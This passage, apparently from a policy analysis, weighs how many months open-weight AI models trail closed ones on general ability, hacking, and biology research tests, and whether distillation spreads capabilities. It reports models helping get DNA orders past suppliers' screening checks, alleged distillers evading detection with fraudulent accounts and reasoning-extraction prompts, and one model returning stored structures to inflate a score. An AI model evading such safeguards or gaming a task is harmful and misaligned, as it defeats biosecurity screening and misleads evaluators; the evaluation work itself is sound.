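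The four-month average lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. To account for uncertainty in its scores, Epoch AI recalculates them many times, each time drawing a new random sample from the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in as few as 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months on the same data.

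That is a large effect, but it is reasonable given how imprecise the scores are. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and its true score could plausibly be between 148 and 159. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5 with a similar margin of error, so the two-point difference could easily be chance.

CAISI estimates longer lags. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

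### Public and private tests

The developers of both models reported more favorable results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. That implies a lag of two months, compared with the eight months CAISI found when it tested the same model.

One likely reason is that anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark. A developer can train a model on very similar tasks, or the questions can end up in the training data by accident. Either way, the model's score rises more than its general ability does. A private benchmark is harder to prepare for because the developer has not seen its questions. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores. Epoch AI therefore thinks its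 four-month figure may be too low.

CAISI's results fit this explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on three public mathematics tests, scoring 96% or 97% on each. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, DeepSeek scored 46% and Opus scored 63%.

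But secrecy is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek's model also did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking challenges that DeepSeek had left out of its report. A developer can choose benchmarks its model does well on, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results. The mathematics tests had also become so easy that good models scored about as well as very good ones.

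Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Opus 4.8. A private test again gave a longer lag. On that test, PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Private tests have biases too. Testers must decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, the model's scores dropped by 5 to 10%. Testers who don't know such techniques will underrate an unfamiliar model, and a determined attacker may find more effective techniques. AISI, the British institute, thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models for this reason.

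### Measurements of hacking ability

Governments have tested AI models' hacking ability more thoroughly than any other dangerous skill. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The seven-month figure came from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Opus 4.5, then seven months old.

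AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. If the problem was long plans, the lag may be longer for any work that takes many steps, including much research.

A second open-weight model, Kimi K3, arrived that month. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' testers gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its own choosing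 on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from the Chrome test alone, so its margin of error was wide.

How far Kimi K3 trails closed models also depends heavily on the choice of tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on programming, web research and office work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 may score higher on this mix than Claude Fable 5, which was less than two months old when Kimi K3's weights were due, though Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Raschka puts Kimi K3 about three months behind on the Progress Index, and in the government tests it scored far below the models that are best at hacking.

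In the autumn, open-weight models reached the level of the spring's big advances in hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could turn a software flaw into a complete, working attack without human help, and had offered it only to trusted defenders. Five months later, in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's new open-weight model was also strong at this kind of work, though that does not mean it would score as well as Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, published by Epoch AI in October, measured GLM-5.3 on a common scale for hacking and found a lag slightly longer than five months.

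AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) provides the most recent measurement. AISI built three new ranges with stronger security, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, a lag of about five months. AISI concluded that its estimate of four to seven months had broadly held.

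Moonshot could perhaps have shortened that lag. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. If so, the five months partly reflect Moonshot's decision, and another developer might decide differently. Fine-tuning the model might also restore some of the ability Moonshot removed.

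### Which open-weight models count

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones. This is close to comparing closed models with open ones only because the strongest Chinese models it tested have public weights. By Raschka's count, on December 3 the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was six months behind, and the best Chinese one was three months behind. An attacker can download either, so the shorter lag is the one that matters for premise 2.

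Hardware can make the lag longer in practice. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people must rent a server or pay a company that runs it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. An individual who wants to avoid leaving a trace with a hosting company might have to wait that long, but well-funded attackers would not.

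The lag also varies between skills. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind, which is near the top of the range for hacking, though the two skills have little in common.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stopped shrinking. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly, from three months to four. Cloutier and colleagues, however, conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era of language models. They identify three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current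 era of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Three eras are weak evidence for a general rule, and the result depends on which models and tests represent each era. The proposed explanation is more useful. A leading company develops a new kind of model and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. If that is right, the lag will be longest just after a breakthrough, which is also when a developer is most likely to consider a gate. An average over quieter months would then understate the gate's usefulness.

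### Closed models that the public never sees

Almost all of these measurements count from a closed model's release, but developers have their best models for some time before that. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in the middle of February 2026, which would mean that 114 days passed before the public got Fable 5. Some models are never released. The weaknesses in cryptography, for example, were found in tests of unreleased models.

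Gates make this problem worse. If a developer restricts a model for two months before releasing it to everyone, the model appears on most public indices two months later. Open-weight models will then look two months closer to the frontier, even though their developers haven't worked any faster. If every closed developer kept its best models behind gates indefinitely, open-weight models could lead the public rankings while remaining well behind the models vetted users had. So when an objector cites a short lag behind the public frontier as evidence against gates, the lag may be short partly because of gates.

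For a gate, the lag should be measured from when the closed model exists to when an equally able open-weight model can be downloaded. The time an open-weight developer spends testing its model before release counts towards the lag, because attackers do not have the model yet. Measured this way, the lag could be two to four months longer than the usual figures, judging by Mythos. Vetted users had Mythos about two months before Fable 5 was released, and Cloutier and colleagues assume that it had finished training nearly two months before that.

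### A defensible range

| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
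| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Work as an agent, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

A defensible estimate for late 2026 is that open-weight models trail the best closed models on sale by four to eight months. The lower end reflects Epoch AI's average and the possibility that testers don't get the best performance from open-weight models. The upper end reflects private tests, which are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

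Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days falls outside the range. This could mean the lag is now shorter, but the figure comes from one model on one index, and the same model was about five months behind on AISI's ranges. The evidence for a shorter lag would be stronger if CAISI or another independent tester found a similar lag on private tests of general ability. None of these figures directly measures research ability, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

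Premise 2 is therefore right about the timing, at least for general ability and hacking. Every lag measured in the table is under a year, and adding two to four months for the time before public release extends the range only to about twelve months. But "within months" is too vague to decide whether a gate is worthwhile. If defenders need six months to prepare, as in the earlier hypothetical case, they would be too late at the short end of the range and in time at the long end.

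## Whether equal scores mean equal research ability

Most of the lags measured so far are for general ability or hacking, but premise 2 is about research. A model can do well on science questions and still be a poor researcher, just as a student can get top marks in exams and then struggle with a first research project. Whether an open-weight model is "comparable" to a closed one therefore depends on what someone wants it to do:

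- Answer expert questions. Somebody already knows the answer, and the model has to supply it.
- Complete a defined research task. The model gets a goal and a way to measure progress, but needs many steps to reach the goal.
- Carry an open-ended investigation to a sound result. The model also has to decide what is worth trying, notice when a result is only noise, and give up on ideas that fail.

Open-weight models come closest to closed ones on expert questions. The gap on defined tasks ranges from nothing to very large. Researchers have published little about how open-weight models perform on open-ended investigations.

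### The same models on four tests

CAISI's July 2026 results for the open-weight GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. The table compares GLM-5.2 with two closed Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so blocked requests should not have lowered their scores much. The last column gives Mythos Preview's odds of success divided by GLM-5.2's.

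| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad part) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 5.6 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by PhD-level experts. It includes only questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's FrontierScience has one part with science olympiad problems and another with open-ended problems that resemble pieces of PhD research. CAISI used only the olympiad part, which is less like research. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported faults in real software. PortBench, the private program-rewriting test on which GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.6, is scored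 by the share of hidden checks that the new program passes.

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored 1.5 points apart on GPQA Diamond, which is within the margin of error, but Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench. Opus 4.8 scored 19 points above GLM-5.2 on PortBench despite scoring half a point below it on GPQA Diamond.

These models score similarly on GPQA Diamond partly because, like CAISI's mathematics tests, it has become too easy for them. Suppose two models both answer the 90 easy questions on a 100-question test correctly, but one solves two of the ten hard questions and the other solves eight. Their scores of 92 and 98 look similar, although the second model can solve four times as many hard problems. Comparing odds corrects for some of this, but if a test has too few hard questions to detect a difference, no calculation can recover it.

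Long tasks also widen small gaps between models because errors accumulate. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35%. Real models can go back and fix mistakes, so the true figures will differ, but a model that is better at noticing its mistakes will also benefit more from the chance to fix them.

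Task length may not explain the whole PortBench gap, because PortBench is also the only private test of the four. It tests programming, which is only one part of most scientific work.

### Expert questions in biology

SecureBio runs the best-known test of practical biology knowledge, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions are about laboratory work with viruses, especially why experiments fail. In April 2026 SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, better than every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists a score of about 61% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The best models still miss about four questions in ten, so this test can distinguish strong models better than GPQA Diamond.

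Progress on biology tests is uneven, however. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the earlier GPT-6 Astra by about three points on virology but did worse on a test of molecular biology methods and on one of rare specialist knowledge. An open-weight model could therefore match OpenAI's newest model on the molecular biology test while trailing GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models around four months ahead of open-weight ones. That agrees with Epoch AI's average, but SecureBio does not say which abilities the figure covers.

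The one-question comparison by bede.im, in which Opus 5.5 refused to answer, slightly favoured the open-weight models. The expert gave 85% to the literature reviews by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 75% to the one by Claude Opus 5, which missed inconsistencies in one of its sources. At a lower effort setting, Kimi K3 also got 75%.

### Defined research tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave models biology software and three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a chosen sequence, programming a laboratory robot, and getting DNA orders past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. PhD biologists who could program did the same tasks, with up to five hours for each. A perfect score was 1.

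| Task | Kimi K2.5 (open) | Qwen3.5 (open) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | GPT-5.4 (closed) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Programming a robot | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Passing suppliers' checks | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.78 | Refused | 0.22 |

Both open-weight models beat the average expert on every task, but the experts were at a disadvantage because they had to write code for jobs they would normally do with design software, and several made programming mistakes. Gemini led the better open-weight model by 0.18 on fragment design, 0.27 on the robot task and 0.21 on the suppliers' checks.

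SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that the first two tasks have well-documented methods, while the third has little published documentation and requires creativity. Models generally did worse on the third task, but Gemini's lead was no larger there than on the robot task. These results therefore do not support the idea that open-weight models fall further behind when a task requires creativity. However, the sample is small, and the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study refused the third task entirely.

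AISI and SecureBio set longer tasks in a joint study. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, asked models to rebuild published AI tools for biology from a description. Each model got the training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, with no internet access. It worked from either the summary of the paper describing the tool or the full text, and made three attempts with each. The score compares the rebuilt tool with the original on one measure, so 100% means that they did equally well. These are the averages with the full paper:

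| Tool | Claude Opus 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Kimi K3 (open) | Qwen3.8-2.4T (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial molecule designer | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| RFdiffusion3 | 22.8% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 18.2% |

All four models matched the original molecule designer, which already scored close to the maximum, so a stronger model had little room to show an advantage. On ProteinMPNN, which finds protein sequences that fit a given shape, Kimi K3 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and much worse than Opus 5, both closed models. Knowing whether a model was open or closed would not have been enough to predict its rank.

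RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures, was the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score there is misleading because the model returned structures from a stored list of known proteins instead of building a tool that could design new ones. Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but its designs lacked a type of folding common in natural proteins. Qwen3.8-2.4T reached 54.7% once, and Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that no model had clearly reproduced the tool. The twelve-hour limit may have been too short, since the original training code also scored zero under it.

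SecureBio later reported scores of 77.9% to 106.6% across the tasks for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. If the model earned those scores without copying known structures, the best closed models are now well ahead of open-weight models on the hardest of these tasks.

Kimi K3's results also depended heavily on the software it ran in. In separate three-hour runs on ProteinMPNN with the full paper, it scored 71.9% in the study's standard setup but zero in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, probably because it kept failing to use the tools correctly. Opus 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed by at most 1.6 points when the models switched to their own developers' software. A tester who tried only Claude Code would have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't do the task at all, but an attacker would keep whichever setup worked.

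Retrying can partly make up for a weaker model. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise each model's best attempt for this reason, and attempts cost only about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. Retrying works when attempts are cheap and success is easy to recognise. In a laboratory, an attempt may take weeks, and the researcher may be unable to tell which of ten promising results is real.

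### Open-ended investigation

Researchers have come closest to testing open-ended work in AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems on subjects such as training-data selection and fine-tuning. The model under test described one experiment at a time, and a second AI agent, the same for every model, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

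Each model's score measured how efficiently it used computing time. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and a model reached it in 20, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, although the uncertainty range was 1.15 to 4.37.

These problems were still tidier than most research because each came with a clear score that a model could check as it worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

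Jaffe and Sherburn also used Fable 5 to check 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature for original ideas. It found no submission with an entirely new component. The human experts' submissions contained no such component either, which weakens this finding as evidence against the models. Most of the experts combined known methods, as the better models did.

The study included three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5. Jaffe and Sherburn left them out of their frontier trend, which covers only models that were at the frontier when they were released. By this measure, none of the three had caught up with the best closed models of its time.

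The trend shows how much a lag in choosing experiments could matter. The frontier's efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of final results has doubled about every 15 months. If an open-weight model were six months behind on both, it would need four times as much computing to match a closed model, but its final results would be about three-quarters as good. An attacker with plenty of time and money might hardly notice the difference, while one who could run only a few experiments would be much worse off.

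In laboratory biology, even the best closed models are weak at choosing experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on 20 decisions that real laboratories had faced in drug discovery and genomics. It gave them the records available at the time, asked for the next step, and compared their answers with the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. Models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They often had the necessary knowledge, since a one-sentence hint could bring it out. None of the five models tested was a leading Chinese open-weight model.

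*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well models adapt and troubleshoot laboratory procedures, found a similar weakness. Models were worse at judgements that experts make from experience than at drawing conclusions from evidence. Claude Opus and the GPT models did better than open-weight models on staining and imaging tasks, possibly because they handle images better.

Experts who worked directly with a closed model were more impressed. For SecureBio, three specialists spent about 22 hours in total working with test versions of GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real, unpublished study. The specialists' judgement was informal, and we can't tell from it whether an open-weight model would have done as well.

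None of these studies gives a lag in months for general research ability. Measuring one would require running the same research tasks on successive open-weight and closed models, as AISI has done for hacking. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines biology tests by Epoch AI's method, could provide a lag, but only for biology, and its tests are largely expert questions and defined tasks. The best clue for now is that GLM-5.2's lag in AISI's hacking tests was longer on whole attacks than on short tasks. Research may follow the same pattern.

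### Whether scores predict practical help

Attackers gain from a model only if it helps them get something done, and a high score does not guarantee that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. All of them had four hours of training in using AI models, but none in the tasks themselves.

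By then, leading models were already outscoring experts on biology tests. Yet only 5.2% of the people with models completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but even that difference could have been due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

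The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues suggest that test scores overstate how much AI models help beginners. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. If they are right, a better model would not help beginners much, and a gap between open-weight and closed models would matter little to them.

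A later study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND challenges that view. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one task in which participants had to choose the right DNA pieces and then join them by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at 41% (12 of 29).

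Choosing the pieces required no manual skill, so a good model should have been able to help, but the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The 41% may overstate manual skill in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis doesn't change the main result, but it suggests that a better model could have helped more people. If so, a gap between open-weight and closed models could matter to beginners too.

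Other studies suggest that models help most with work that people do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners' performance on such tasks with and without models. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, accuracy rose from 5% to 17% with models, so most answers were still wrong. Planning an experiment well is also different from getting it to work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA work, states that its scores do not directly measure whether models improve laboratory results.

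Automation can narrow that gap. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a laboratory robot, while an assistant loaded them and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. An attacker with such a robot would depend less on manual skill and more on the model's quality.

Nobody in the summer 2025 trial used an open-weight model, so the trial offers no direct comparison. It also provides little evidence about the open-weight models that people can download now. GPT-5 became available to participants during the trial, and CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched it by April 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that about a year of progress made a practical difference to models' advice. No one yet knows whether four to eight months of progress would do the same.

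### What "comparable" has to mean

The marginal-risk objection requires that the people a gate would stop could do about as much harm with an open-weight model as with a closed one, even if open-weight models are worse at other tasks. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to use the internet alone, an open-weight model or a closed model on a harmless project whose steps resemble those of a harmful one.

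Suppose that 5% of people finish a task with the internet alone and 22% finish it with the closed model. If 20% finish it with the open-weight model, that model provides 15 of the 17 percentage points of uplift, and restricting access to the closed model would withhold only the other 2. If 8% finish it with the open-weight model, the restriction would withhold 14 points. The two models could have identical scores on GPQA Diamond in either case.

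Such a trial would need to include experienced scientists as well as beginners, because experts can spot a model's errors and may benefit from different kinds of help. Participants using the open-weight model should also have the advantages of a determined attacker, such as fine-tuning, the best available software and many attempts. Otherwise the trial would overestimate what a gate can achieve.

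The answer depends on the harm. If an attack needs only abilities that open-weight models already have, closed models' advantage on harder tasks does not matter. The molecule designer in ReproBAIT is a harmless example, since all four models could rebuild the part that the researchers tested. A gate is more useful when a closed model is the first to do something that no open-weight model can do even after many attempts.

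A gate based on general research ability also covers dangers that nobody has listed, so the marginal-risk objection to it holds only if open-weight models are comparable in untested fields too. The most convincing evidence would be good results on open-ended investigations in several sciences, because skill at choosing experiments and judging results carries over to new problems. The evidence for premise 2 is weakest on this kind of work.

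## Whether the ability would spread whatever closed developers do

Premise 3 of the objection is that open-weight models will reach comparable research ability whatever closed developers decide. The objection needs a gate to make little difference to how soon this happens, because a gate that added a year to the lag would give defenders another year. Few people would dispute the weaker claim that a gate cannot hold the ability back forever. Whether the stronger claim is true depends on how open-weight developers catch up.

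### Falling costs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a new capability reaches a few developers first and many later. Each year a dollar buys more computing, and better training methods get more out of it, so the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling. More developers can then afford to train such a model. The richest developers stay ahead even as older capabilities spread, because they can use their budgets to train a better model than anyone had before.

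If nothing else helped a follower, its lag would depend on two numbers. Let R be how many times more the leader spends on training, and let g be the factor by which the cost of a given level falls each year. Then:

lag in years = ln R / ln g

If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower, the follower is 2.1 years behind when costs fall threefold a year and about 11 months behind when they fall thirteenfold.

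The thirteenfold rate is an estimate from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. These are the costs of running a model, but training costs may be falling more slowly.

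Open-weight models trail by four to eight months. Even at the thirteenfold rate, a six-month lag would mean that the leader uses less than four times as much computing as the follower. Either the followers have much more computing than in the ten-to-one example, or something else is helping them.

A gate doesn't make computing more expensive, so falling costs limit what it can achieve. In the ten-to-one example, even a gate that closed every other route would delay open-weight models by one or two years, provided somebody kept paying to train them.

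### Copied methods and restricted chips

Followers could in theory make up for a smaller budget by inventing better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives reasons to doubt that they will. Many of the field's main innovations, including the first reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have the most computing power for experiments. Leading developers can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

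Copying takes less computing than inventing, since a follower can skip the experiments that failed. If copying matters a lot, followers should use a smaller share of their computing for experiments and a larger share for the final training run. Epoch AI checked this with figures that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's figures fitted the prediction and Z.ai's did not. With only three data points in all, the result was inconclusive.

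A gate restricts who can use a model but doesn't keep its design secret. Researchers can still publish a method or take it with them to a new employer. Rivals learn from the announcement of a gated model alone that an approach works, and that may be the most useful thing to know before spending a large sum on it.

Governments have more influence over chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and announced further limits in November 2026. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports a complaint by Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, after the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 in June. Khan said that banning the model while selling China the chips to build its own was "a gift to China". If chip limits slow open-weight developers, premise 3 can still be true as worded, because it concerns only what closed developers decide,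 but a government could not rely on it so easily.

### Distillation

A gate most directly affects the route called distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, which examined how common distillation is. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for one expensive query and use the answer repeatedly.

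In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Together, the six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) make most of the leading open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5.

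The agencies also described how the companies avoided detection. They opened fraudulent accounts, spread requests across many addresses, and bought access through resellers that remove customer information. They sometimes prompted a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to recover reasoning that the developer hides. If a developer blocked one route, the operators switched to another automatically. The agencies suggested that developers should secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that honest customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

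China rejects the accusation. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang called it a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. The two governments had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

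How much distillation contributes matters more for premise 3 than whether it is proper. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and the US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, listing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, similarly argues that answers from a frontier model give a student model an excellent start in learning to reason, but that Chinese companies would not slow down much without those answers.

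The number of queries to closed models doesn't settle whether the ability would spread whatever their developers do. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, according to a memo from Fudan University in Shanghai. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that about 13 million of these came from MiniMax and 3.4 million from Moonshot. That leaves very few for DeepSeek, with a negligible effect on its models according to Interconnects, yet DeepSeek made some of the best open-weight models of the period.

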